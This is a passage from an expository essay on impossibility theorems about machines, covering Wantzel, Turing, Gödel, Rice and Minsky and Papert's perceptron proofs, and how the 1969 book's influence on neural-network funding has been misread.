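# How past impossibility arguments about machines were read and misread

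## What an impossibility theorem says and what it leaves out

An impossibility theorem about machines is a proof that no member of a defined class of machines can do a defined task to a defined standard. Twice in the twentieth century, many people took a mathematical result to show that machines could not do something important. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published theorems about the limits of perceptrons, an early kind of learning machine, and readers widely took them to mean the end of neural networks. The other case began with the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which concern what follows from a fixed set of axioms. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that they prove the human mind is not a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

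Neural networks now underlie nearly all leading AI systems, and philosophers still dispute what, if anything, Gödel's theorems imply about minds. Both cases bear on a current debate, in which some researchers use theorems, some closely related to Gödel's, to argue that nobody can guarantee that an AI system will behave as its makers intend, or that no language model can avoid stating falsehoods. Such results carry unusual authority. In physics, where they are called "no-go theorems", they have stopped whole research programmes, as Dardashti (2021) notes in *No-go Theorems*, yet there has been relatively little work on what a theorem of this type can establish in general.

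### The parts of an impossibility argument

An impossibility theorem fixes a class of machines, a task and a standard of success. The standard is easy to overlook. A proof that no machine gets every input right does not rule out one that gets nearly all of them right, and a proof that no machine succeeds within a given limit on time or memory does not rule out one that succeeds with more. The theorem alone does not establish anything about a particular computer or a human brain. An argument about those also needs linking premises, which are claims outside the theorem that apply its conclusion to real machines or minds. These premises typically assert that the real machine or mind belongs to the theorem's class, and that people want it to do the same task to the same standard.

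A problem from school geometry has all of these parts. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no procedure with ruler and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts. (His contemporaries hardly noticed, according to *Why was Wantzel overlooked for a century?* (Lützen, 2009).) Ruler and compass can produce only lengths that come from arithmetic and repeated square roots, but a third of a 60-degree angle depends on a cubic equation that square roots cannot solve.

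Here the instruments correspond to the machine, and the theorem covers only a narrow class of them. Lützen (2011) points out that the ruler may only join two given points with a straight line, and the compass may only draw a circle with a given centre and radius. If the ruler has marks on it, any angle can be trisected by a method the ancient Greeks knew. Fan (2004), in *Marked Ruler as a Tool for Geometric Constructions*, explores what else such a ruler can do. If the task is to trisect only a right angle, the unmarked ruler and compass are enough, because an angle of 30 degrees is easy to construct. They can also trisect any angle approximately, because repeated halving produces a quarter of the angle, a sixteenth, a sixty-fourth and so on, and the sum of these pieces comes as close to a third as anyone likes. For a 60-degree angle, the first five pieces add up to about 19.98 degrees, compared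 with the exact answer of 20.

Concluding from Wantzel's theorem that a carpenter cannot cut a piece of wood to a third of a given angle requires the linking premises that the carpenter owns no protractor and cares about errors much smaller than the width of the saw blade. Neither premise is true of carpenters, but that does not affect the theorem. The theorem may even be useful, since people who know it can turn to the methods it does not rule out. *No-Go Theorems* (2013), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, makes this point about impossibility results in general and adds that it is crucial to determine exactly what they rule out.

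### Turing machines and formal systems

The theorems that follow cover a broad class of machines, whereas Wantzel's covers a narrow class of instruments. *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) defined this class of machines. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape divided into squares, which it scans one at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table determines what the machine writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing's first example prints the sequence 010101… with four states. In the first state the machine writes 0 and moves right, in the second it moves right, in the third it writes 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first.

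Such a table can be written as a number, so one machine can take another's table as input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads any machine's table from its tape and computes whatever that machine would. An ordinary computer running a program does much the same, which is why theorists use "program" and "Turing machine" more or less interchangeably.

To draw conclusions about computing in general, Turing already needed a linking premise. He had to assume that whatever a person could calculate by following fixed rules, one of his machines could calculate too. His main argument was that a person working with pencil and paper takes in only so many symbols at a glance and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. He conceded that all arguments for the assumption are fundamentally "appeals to intuition", but it has held up well. Gödel, the logician Alonzo Church and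 Turing proposed different definitions of computability in the mid-1930s, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the definitions all turned out to be equivalent. Few people contest the assumption, now called the Church–Turing thesis, but it is still a premise rather than a theorem.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, stated so explicitly that a machine can check any proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms govern the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, complete if it always proves one or the other, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system must be consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can prove false statements as long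 as its theorems don't contradict one another. Much of the dispute about minds and machines depends on this difference between soundness and consistency.

Formal systems and Turing machines are equivalent in terms of output. Given a formal system, a machine can go through all strings of symbols in order of length, check which are proofs, and print what each one proves, so that every theorem eventually appears. Conversely, if a machine prints sentences of arithmetic, including everything that follows logically from the ones it prints, some formal system has exactly those sentences as its theorems. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, treats this correspondence as uncontroversial, and both sides of the debate about Gödel and the mind accept it. A limit on what a formal system can prove is therefore also a limit on what the corresponding machine can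 print, but it does not follow that people can do any better.

### The diagonal argument and the halting problem

The limits on programs and on proof both come from the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We can number all possible programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each program each of these numbers as an input. On each input, a program either halts, meaning that it finishes, or runs forever. The table shows the results for the first few programs and inputs in an invented list.

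| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **halts** | runs forever | halts | halts |
| Program 2 | halts | **halts** | runs forever | halts |
| Program 3 | runs forever | runs forever | **runs forever** | halts |
| Program 4 | halts | runs forever | halts | **runs forever** |
| Diagonal reversed | runs forever | runs forever | halts | halts |

The bottom row reverses each of the bold entries on the diagonal. It differs from program 1 on input 1, from program 2 on input 2, and so on, so it cannot match the row of any program on the list, however long the list is. Therefore, no program behaves as the bottom row describes.

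Suppose there were a halting checker, a program that takes any program and any input and always correctly reports, in finite time, whether that program halts on that input. The bottom row would then be easy to program. On input *n*, the new program uses the checker to find out whether program *n* halts on input *n*. If it does, the new program loops forever; if it doesn't, the new program stops. The new program must itself be on the list, say as program *k*. On input *k* it halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so there is no halting checker. Computer scientists therefore call the halting problem undecidable, meaning that no single program gives the right answer in every case.

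Textbooks usually credit the result to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, find that the paper contains neither the problem nor the proof just given. Turing designed his machines to run forever. He used a diagonal argument to show that no machine can tell which machines go on printing digits forever, and he used that result to show that no machine can tell whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. This second problem is essentially the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar proof in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the phrase "halting problem" in 1958.

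The theorem rules out a single machine that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Weaker standards can be met. A program that runs other programs and reports "halts" when they do never gives a wrong answer, though it sometimes gives none. For any single program and input, a correct machine exists, because either the machine that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is right about that case.

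The class matters as well. A real computer has finite memory, so a program on it that never halts must eventually return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself, and Hamkins and Nenu point out that this repetition is easy to recognise. The hard cases are computations that run forever without repeating, which need unlimited memory. The halting problem for a laptop is therefore decidable in principle, but this is little help in practice, because a machine with one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible configurations and the obvious checker might have to wait through all of them.

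### Gödel's two theorems

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson derives a version of Gödel's first theorem from the halting problem in a few lines in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. Suppose a sound and complete formal system could express statements about Turing machines. To find out whether a given machine halts, one could go through the system's proofs until reaching a proof that the machine halts or a proof that it does not. Completeness guarantees that such a proof exists, and soundness guarantees that its conclusion is true. This procedure would be a halting checker, which cannot exist, so no such system can exist either.

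The first incompleteness theorem is usually stated in a slightly stronger form, which assumes only consistency where this argument assumes soundness. With an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936, the theorem is that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains statements the system neither proves nor refutes.

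Gödel's own proof also produces an example. By coding formulas and proofs as numbers, he could construct, for a given system F, a sentence G of arithmetic that F proves equivalent to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, and so contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to that fact. Logicians call G the Gödel sentence of F. They sometimes also call it "undecidable", but this describes one sentence in one system, whereas the undecidability of the halting problem concerns an infinite family of questions and every possible program.

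Gödel's theorem concerns proof in a particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles out as a common misreading the idea that he found truths nobody can ever prove. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a system that proves G, although the new system has its own Gödel sentence. The arithmetical condition also matters, because some theories that don't meet it are complete. Two examples are the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and elementary Euclidean geometry. In both, a program can decide which statements are theorems.

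The second incompleteness theorem is that if F is a consistent formal system containing enough elementary arithmetic, then F does not prove Con(F), the arithmetical sentence that expresses the consistency of F. (It needs slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem.) Like the first theorem, it limits what F proves, and a different system may prove Con(F). Koellner gives the example of Peano arithmetic, whose consistency is proved by a stronger system, second-order arithmetic. Second-order arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and the same is true of each stronger system in the hierarchy.

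The second theorem also gives an example of a system that is consistent but unsound. A consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom that F is inconsistent creates no contradiction, even though the enlarged system now proves a falsehood.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of this kind, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the full proof.

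The proof turns a checker for the property into a halting checker. For example, a program has the doubling property if it always returns twice its input. To find out whether some program A halts on some input, we can write a new program that runs A on that input, ignores the result, and then doubles its own input. The new program doubles every number if A halts and never returns anything if A runs forever. A checker for doubling would therefore reveal whether A halts, which no program can do in general. The same construction works for any other non-trivial property, including those people most want to check, such as whether a program does what its specification requires. This is why the theorem appeals to people who argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe.

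Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text or its running time. Whether a program stops within a million steps on a given input, for example, can be settled by running it for a million steps. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that may answer "don't know", or one that accepts only programs of a restricted form. Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, observes that most real programs are written so that it is quite easy to see that they halt. A program whose only loops repeat a fixed number of times must halt, for instance. He cites Terminator, a tool from Byron Cook's work at Microsoft, which had good success in finding out whether programs could hang. The theorem limits a checker that has to judge any program it is given, so programmers can avoid that limit by agreeing to write only what their checker can handle, though they may have to give up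 some programs they would have liked to write.

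## What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons in 1969

The theorems of Turing and Rice apply to every possible program. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied a much narrower class of machines, named after an invention by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The main proofs need little more than school algebra, and each applies to a precisely defined kind of machine. The book also contains opinions about larger machines, but none of its proofs support those opinions.

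### Rosenblatt's perceptron and its learning theorem

Rosenblatt described the perceptron in 1958 and then built one in hardware, the Mark 1. Its input was a grid of 400 light sensors, known as the retina. Wires connected the sensors in a largely random pattern to 512 association units, each of which switched on or off depending on the sensors wired to it. The association units fed 8 output units. An output unit added up the weights of the association units that were on and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the output units, not the wiring from the sensors.

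A perceptron has a set of fixed features φ₁, φ₂, … (the association units in the Mark 1), each either 1 (on) or 0 (off). It has a weight for each feature, *w*₁, *w*₂, …, and a threshold θ. The output is 1 if *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Training uses examples with known answers. If the machine gets an example right, nothing changes. If it outputs 0 where the answer is 1, the procedure adds 1 to the weight of every feature that is on and lowers the threshold by 1. If it outputs 1 where the answer is 0, the procedure does the opposite. The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that if some choice of weights and threshold gets every example right, this procedure will find such a choice after a finite number of corrections.

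In the proof, the threshold becomes the weight of an extra feature that is always on, and all the weights form a vector **w**, which starts at zero. For examples whose answer is 0, the signs of the features are reversed, so that a correct total is always positive. Suppose some vector **w*** of length 1 gets every example right with a total of at least γ. Each correction then increases the component of **w** in the direction of **w*** by at least γ. Corrections happen only when the current total is zero or negative, so each one increases the squared length of **w** by at most *R*², where *R* is the length of the longest feature vector. After *k* corrections, *k*γ ≤ |**w**| ≤ *R*√*k*, so *k* ≤ (*R*/γ)². For 512 features and a γ of 0.1, the limit is about 51,000 corrections.

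This guarantee holds only if suitable weights exist, in which case the examples are called linearly separable. Minsky and Papert (1968), in *Linear Separation and Learning*, a reprint of one of the book's chapters, compared the perceptron with a machine that stores every example. The storing machine works for any set of examples but needs enough memory to hold them all. The perceptron sometimes needs much less memory, but it works perfectly only on linearly separable examples. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, found nothing in the large literature on perceptrons about which tasks meet this condition.

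### Exclusive-or

Even exclusive-or, a very small task, fails to meet it. The task has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single threshold unit with weights *a* and *b* could do this, firing when *ax*₁ + *bx*₂ > θ. Each possible input then puts a condition on the weights.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
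| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *b* > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so *a* + *b* > θ, which contradicts the last row. No choice of weights works, so no method can find one.

A network can compute exclusive-or with one additional unit, called a hidden unit, between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit *h* fires when *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5, and the output unit fires when *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*h* > 0.5.

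| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h* | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*h* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit is on only when both inputs are on. Minsky and Papert's definition allows a perceptron to have this unit among its features, so a perceptron can compute exclusive-or if one of its features depends on both inputs. Training can't give this ability to a perceptron whose features each depend on a single input, because training never changes the features.

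### Why the features need a restriction

A theorem about what perceptrons cannot do therefore has to limit their features. Minsky and Papert note that otherwise any task would be possible, since a single feature could compute the answer and the rest of the machine could pass it on. Even very simple features can suffice if there are enough of them. A mask is a feature that is on exactly when every point in some chosen set is active. In 1967, Minsky and Papert proved that a weighted sum of masks can represent any yes-or-no property of figures on a finite retina. But a retina with *n* points has 2ⁿ masks, which is over a million for 20 points and about 10^120 for the Mark 1's 400 sensors.

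Minsky and Papert wanted to know when a machine can judge a whole figure by combining many small, independent tests. Their first definition of such a judgement was "conjunctive localness". A property is conjunctively local of order *k* if there is a set of tests, each depending on at most *k* points, such that a figure has the property exactly when it passes every test. Convexity is conjunctively local of order 3. A figure is not convex if and only if it contains two points *p* and *r* but lacks some point *q* on the straight line between them, so it is enough to test every triple in which *q* lies between *p* and *r*.

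Connectedness, the property of being all in one piece, is not conjunctively local of any order. If it were conjunctively local of order *k*, there would be a set of tests, each depending on at most *k* points, such that a figure is connected exactly when it passes all of them. The proof uses two long parallel bars with *k* + 1 separate squares marked in the gap between them. Filling any one of the squares would join the bars. When all the squares are empty, the figure is disconnected, so it must fail some test. That test depends on at most *k* points, so at least one square contains none of them. Filling that square connects the figure without changing the test's result, so a connected figure fails the test, which contradicts the assumption.

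Requiring every test to agree is a narrow way of combining evidence, so Minsky and Papert replaced it with the perceptron's weighted vote. The vote includes unanimity as a special case. If each feature is on when its test fails and has a weight of −1, the machine can require a total above −1, which a figure reaches only by passing every test. The order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any one of its features depends on, and the order of a task is the lowest order of any perceptron that performs it. Exclusive-or has order 2. The 1967 paper gives orders for many other tasks, including those below.

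| Task | Order |
|---|---|
| At least *M* points are active | 1 |
| Exactly *M* points are active | 2 |
| The figure is solid and convex | at most 3 |
| The figure is the outline of a complete circle | at most 4 |
| An odd number of points is active | the number of points on the retina |
| The figure is connected | grows without limit as the retina grows |

The order of a task is hard to guess. Hollow squares have order 3, although comparing the lengths of the sides might seem to take at least four points. Combining two easy tasks can also produce a very hard one. If the retina has three equal regions A, B and C, checking whether A contains more active points than C is a task of order 1, and so is checking whether B contains more than C. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of checking both at once exceeds any fixed limit as the regions grow.

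Besides perceptrons of limited order, Minsky and Papert studied diameter-limited perceptrons, in which each feature may depend on any number of points as long as they all lie within a small circle. Rosenblatt had also described machines with more layers and with feedback loops. In a 1970 review quoted in the blog post *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"*, H. D. Block objected that the book had examined only a severely limited class of machines.

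### Parity needs a feature that depends on every point

The parity task is to fire when an odd number of points is active. With two points this is exclusive-or, and a second proof of that case introduces the method for the general one. Suppose again that a unit fires correctly when *ax*₁ + *bx*₂ > θ. Swapping the two points does not change how many are active, so *bx*₁ + *ax*₂ > θ is also a correct rule. For any input, either both totals exceed θ or neither does, so their average exceeds θ exactly when they do. The averaged rule is therefore correct too. Its weights are equal, so its total is *cm*, where *c* = (*a* + *b*)/2 and *m* is the number of active points.

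As *m* goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the total would have to start at or below θ, rise above it and come back down. But *cm* is a straight line, so it cannot rise and then fall. Adding a mask for the pair, with a weight of −2, makes the total 2*m* − *m*², a parabola that equals 0, 1 and 0 at the three values of *m*. The mask is the hidden unit from the exclusive-or network.

Suppose a perceptron of order *k* computes parity on a retina with *n* points. Any feature that depends on at most *k* points can be written as a weighted sum of masks on at most *k* points. For instance, "point 1 is on and point 2 is off" is *x*₁(1 − *x*₂) = *x*₁ − *x*₁*x*₂. We can therefore assume that all the features are masks.

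The next step is to average the weights over all *n*! ways of rearranging the points. Parity is the same after any rearrangement, so the averaged machine still gives the right answers, and all masks of the same size now have the same weight. When *m* points are active, the number of active masks of size *j* is the number of ways to choose *j* points from *m*, which is *m*(*m* − 1)…(*m* − *j* + 1)/*j*!, a polynomial in *m* of degree *j*. The machine's total is therefore a polynomial *P*(*m*) of degree at most *k*.

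*P*(*m*) must exceed θ when *m* is odd and must not exceed it when *m* is even. If some total equals θ exactly, raising θ slightly removes the tie without changing any answer. *P*(*m*) − θ then changes sign between each pair of consecutive integers from 0 to *n*, which makes *n* sign changes. A polynomial crosses zero at most as many times as its degree, so *k* is at least *n*, and some feature must depend on every point of the retina.

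Minsky and Papert proved that even with such a feature, a perceptron built from masks needs every mask to compute parity. They also proved that if the totals for odd and even figures are to differ by at least 2, the average weight of masks with *j* points must be larger than 2ʲ in magnitude. On a retina of 20 points, the largest weight is then over a million. They estimated that storing the weights takes more memory than storing a complete list of the figures with even parity.

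Parity is still easy for a program that goes through the points one at a time, because it needs to store only whether the count so far is odd or even.

### Connectedness

The book's introduction uses four figures to prove that no diameter-limited perceptron can recognise connectedness. Each figure has three long parallel lines, at the top, middle and bottom. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle line to one of the other two.

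| Left stroke joins the middle to | Right stroke joins the middle to | Is the figure connected? |
|---|---|---|
| top | top | no, the bottom line is separate |
| bottom | top | yes |
| top | bottom | yes |
| bottom | bottom | no, the top line is separate |

The lines are several times longer than the diameter of any feature's region, so no feature depends on both ends. The machine's total is therefore the sum of a contribution from features near the left end, a contribution from features near the right end, and a contribution *M* from all the others, which is the same for all four figures. Call the left contribution *L* when the stroke goes to the top and *L*′ when it goes to the bottom, and define *R* and *R*′ in the same way for the right end. To classify the first three figures correctly, the perceptron must satisfy:

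- *L* + *R* + *M* ≤ θ
- *L*′ + *R* + *M* > θ
- *L* + *R*′ + *M* > θ

Adding the second and third lines and subtracting the first gives *L*′ + *R*′ + *M* > θ. The perceptron therefore wrongly accepts the fourth figure as connected. These are the same inequalities as for exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

The argument does not cover a perceptron whose features each depend on only a few points that may be far apart, because one feature could then compare the two ends. A small case from the 1967 paper shows why such features still aren't enough. The figures have seven rows of four squares each, with the first, third, fifth and seventh rows completely filled. A figure is connected exactly when each of the other three rows contains at least one filled square. A figure with 4, 1 and 1 filled squares in these rows is therefore connected, while one with 3, 3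 and 0 is not.

Rearranging the squares within the three rows or exchanging the rows doesn't change whether a figure here is connected, so the averaging method applies. After averaging, an order-2 perceptron's total depends only on the number of filled squares in these rows, the number of pairs of them in the same row and the number of pairs in different rows. These counts are 6, 6 and 9 for both figures, so the perceptron gives them the same total and gets one of them wrong.

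The general proof uses *m* variable rows of 4*m*² squares between *m* + 1 filled ones. If a perceptron of order *k* recognises connectedness, averaging within the rows turns its total into a polynomial of degree at most *k* in *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ, the numbers of filled squares in the variable rows. This polynomial must be above the threshold exactly when none of these numbers is zero. Setting *xᵢ* = (*t* − (2*i* − 1))² gives a polynomial in *t* of degree at most 2*k*. As *t* runs from 0 to 2*m*, exactly one of the numbers is zero at each odd *t* and none is zero at each even *t*. The polynomial therefore crosses the threshold 2*m* times, so *k* is at least *m*. On 21 rows of 400 squares, for example, some feature must depend on at least 10 points.

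That is a weak bound for 8,400 squares, and Minsky and Papert soon found stronger ones. The book's example is a 100 by 100 retina whose opposite edges join, so that a figure leaving on the right comes back on the left. Any perceptron that recognises connectedness on this retina needs features that each depend on many hundreds of points. The 1967 paper puts the order for this type of retina at about a twelfth of the number of points, or roughly 830 here. Features of this size are not local in any useful sense, and Minsky and Papert saw little hope that a modest random selection would include the right ones.

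Like parity, connectedness is easy to compute on a different type of machine. The 1967 paper includes a program that scans the retina and follows the edges of the figure, storing only two positions at a time. For a retina of 10,000 points, this takes about 27 bits of working memory. Minsky and Papert concluded that connectedness has an "inherently serial character", meaning that it suits a machine whose next step depends on the results of earlier ones.

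### Which weights exist and which weights a machine can learn

All of these proofs concern whether suitable weights exist, not how a machine might learn them. If no weights make a diameter-limited perceptron recognise connectedness, then neither more data nor a better training procedure will help. Back-propagation, a method for training networks with several layers of weights, later succeeded without refuting any theorem in the book, because it trains machines outside the class that the theorems cover. The theorems also imply nothing about whether a larger machine could learn these tasks.

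The book also criticises perceptron learning, on separate grounds. Minsky and Papert argue that the convergence theorem offers almost no practical assurance. A real machine has a finite number of possible settings, so it could also find the right one by trying them all. The important question is how much faster it learns than that. For parity with masks as features, the bound of (*R*/γ)² corrections works out at 10ⁿ for *n* points. This is only an upper limit, but they estimate that learning the largest weight alone would take at least 2ⁿ presentations of a single figure. They also report that for some geometric tasks, the time to converge grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

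Minsky and Papert denied that they opposed learning machines. They thought that learning at a useful speed requires a suitable initial structure, and they cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program, in which adjusting weights worked well because the features suited the game. They expected a perceptron with general-purpose features to fail on a high-order task. The results on parity and connectedness support that expectation for perceptrons of limited order.

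### What the authors asserted without proof

Other claims in the book have less support. According to the introduction, perceptron experiments had generally been disappointing, with machines doing well on very simple problems but much worse as the problems became harder. Other people ran these experiments, and the introduction does not analyse any of them. Another passage suggests that animals need more than nerve cells summing signals to perceive connectedness. Minsky and Papert explicitly state the premise behind this suggestion, that the known functions of receptor cells are all diameter-limited.

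The claims about networks with more than one layer of threshold units mattered more. The simplest example is the Gamba machine, named after A. Gamba, who built several in the early 1960s. Its features are threshold units that can each depend on the whole retina, so limits on order do not apply to it. In the 1967 paper, Minsky and Papert showed that such a machine can compute parity with one hidden unit per point. The first hidden unit fires if more than zero points are active, the second if more than one is, and so on. The output unit adds their outputs with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. If three points are active, the first three units fire and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four are active, the total is 0. Two hidden units and an output unit are also enough for the comparison of regions A, B and C, which no perceptron of fixed order can compute.

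The authors thought these successes were misleading. They were "quite certain" that deeper geometric properties remained out of reach, and they conjectured that recognising connectedness would take nearly as many hidden units as there are closed curves on the retina, a number that grows exponentially. They offered no proof, and said that their averaging method did not extend to the inner layer of weights. They pointed out that there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible yes-or-no tasks on *n* points, so most of them must need an impractically large machine. But this is true of every kind of computer, so it doesn't establish anything about connectedness in particular.

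Their conjecture was about two layers, and with more layers the number of units need not grow exponentially. One group of units can record which pairs of active points are neighbours. The next can record which pairs are joined by a path of at most two steps, by trying every possible midpoint. Each later group can double the path length in the same way. On a 100 by 100 retina, 14 doublings cover every possible path, and a final stage checks that a path connects every pair of active points. This design needs around a trillion units for each doubling, but that number grows only as the cube of the number of points.

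The best-known of the unproved claims is in the final chapter of the 1969 book, on pages 231 and 232. Minsky and Papert list the virtues that make the perceptron worth studying, including its linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity as a form of parallel computation, and see no reason to suppose that these carry over to the many-layered version. They call explaining or rejecting their "intuitive judgement" that the extension is "sterile" an important research problem. They allow that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer machines, or a deep reason why nobody had found one. They therefore leave the question open, though they clearly expect the extension to prove sterile.

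Minsky and Papert (1972) returned to the Gamba machine in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, a memo dated 1 January 1972 whose text also appeared in the 1971 progress report of MIT's Project MAC. They wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about the machine's computational capabilities, but they believed that "it can do little more than can a low order perceptron". They meant, roughly, that it could recognise some relations between points but could not do much with relations between those relations. Parity is a counterexample to the belief as worded, because it has the highest possible order and their 1967 paper had shown how a Gamba machine computes it.

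## How the perceptron book was received and what happened to the funding

Many histories credit *Perceptrons* with ending the first wave of neural network research. Lehigh University's *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, a library exhibition page, links the book's criticisms to a period when the field was unpopular. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes a stronger version from 1988, in which Rosenblatt oversold his machine, Minsky and Papert pointed out its limits, and funding then moved almost entirely to their own approach. Their approach, symbolic AI, builds intelligence from programs that operate on explicit symbols and rules. Minsky gave a similar account in 1981, recalling that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those".

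The dates do not fit well with the claim that the perceptron book caused the decline in neural network research. Of the three American groups that led the early work, two had turned to other subjects at least two years before the book came out, and the third, Rosenblatt's, was already having trouble raising money.

### The publicity of 1958

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) had supported Rosenblatt's programme since July 1957, according to the preface of Rosenblatt (1962), his main book on perceptrons. In July 1958 the ONR announced the project to the press in Washington, where Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704 computer. The simulated perceptron had to learn to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field. It named the correct side in 97 of 100 trials, and Rosenblatt said it had learned the difference after seeing 30 to 40 squares. The *New York Times* reported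 that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

Rosenblatt (1958) encouraged such expectations by announcing, in his laboratory's magazine that summer, the coming birth of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". The demonstration fell far short of this. Olazaran explains that the perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on its retina. It could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared at random on either side.

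Rosenblatt was more careful in his technical work. His 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems, and he called two of them, separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations, the "most baffling impediments" to further progress. He also complained about the newspapers, one of which had run a headline about a Frankenstein monster. But Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the grant at ONR, told Olazaran that the office welcomed the coverage because a government agency needs public support.

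Symbolic AI later received similar publicity. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also featured a robot built by Charles Rosen's group, and Rosen remembered the attention as useful, despite what he called "a lot of rubbish" in the text. Rosenblatt's claims annoyed other researchers, but both sides made headlines with large promises, so overselling does not explain why one kept its funding and the other lost it.

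### The argument circulated before the book

Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the same high school in New York, and they argued in public at conferences from the late 1950s. In January 1961 Minsky argued in "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" that randomly connected networks could probably never recognise figures made of two separate parts. In a review in the same volume of the journal, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer. Hawkins added that intermediate units would remove these limits, but that nobody had found a general way to train them. Rosenblatt recommended Minsky's article to his own readers as an entertaining statement of the views of the "loyal opposition".

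The best-known limitation of the perceptron was already in print eight years before the book. Minsky and Papert started their joint project around 1963, when Papert came to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They did so partly because, as Minsky told Olazaran, neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" and did not seem to be getting anywhere. He and Papert therefore tried to work out what such machines could do.

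Minsky and Papert published some of their results before the book appeared. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded their 1967 paper, which proved many of the theorems, under ONR contracts. Their reprinted chapter replaced an MIT memo of March 1968. The early neural network researchers whom Olazaran interviewed confirmed that many of the book's points had affected their field by the mid-1960s, through debates and informal contact as well as papers. So even though the decline began before the book was published in 1969, Minsky and Papert may have contributed to it.

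### Why two of the three groups left

All three groups were stuck on the same technical problem. The training rules for a single layer require the right answer for each unit, and a hidden unit has no right answer of its own. When a network with hidden units makes a mistake, these rules do not determine which units should have behaved differently, so they cannot be used to adjust the earlier weights.

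Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University worked with units called Adalines. In 1959 Widrow and his colleague Marcian Hoff had devised the least-mean-squares (LMS) rule for training them. The rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input on that connection. A Madaline combined several Adalines, using a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, to produce the final output. In 1962 Widrow described a procedure for training the second layer too. It searched for the smallest changes to the first layer that would correct the output, and changed the second layer only if no such changes worked. The procedure worked in experiments with three units in the first layer and one in the second, but it had no guarantee like the one for a single layer. Widrow told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general rule, and gave this as his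 reason for leaving the field.

Meanwhile, the LMS rule was succeeding in other applications. In 1967 Widrow and his colleagues published work on an antenna that learned to reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal, using what amounted to a single neuron without a threshold. Engineers at Bell Laboratories applied similar adaptive filters to telephone lines, where they could quadruple the amount of data a line carried. Widrow recalled that it was easy to choose this work, which made him happy, over work that frustrated him.

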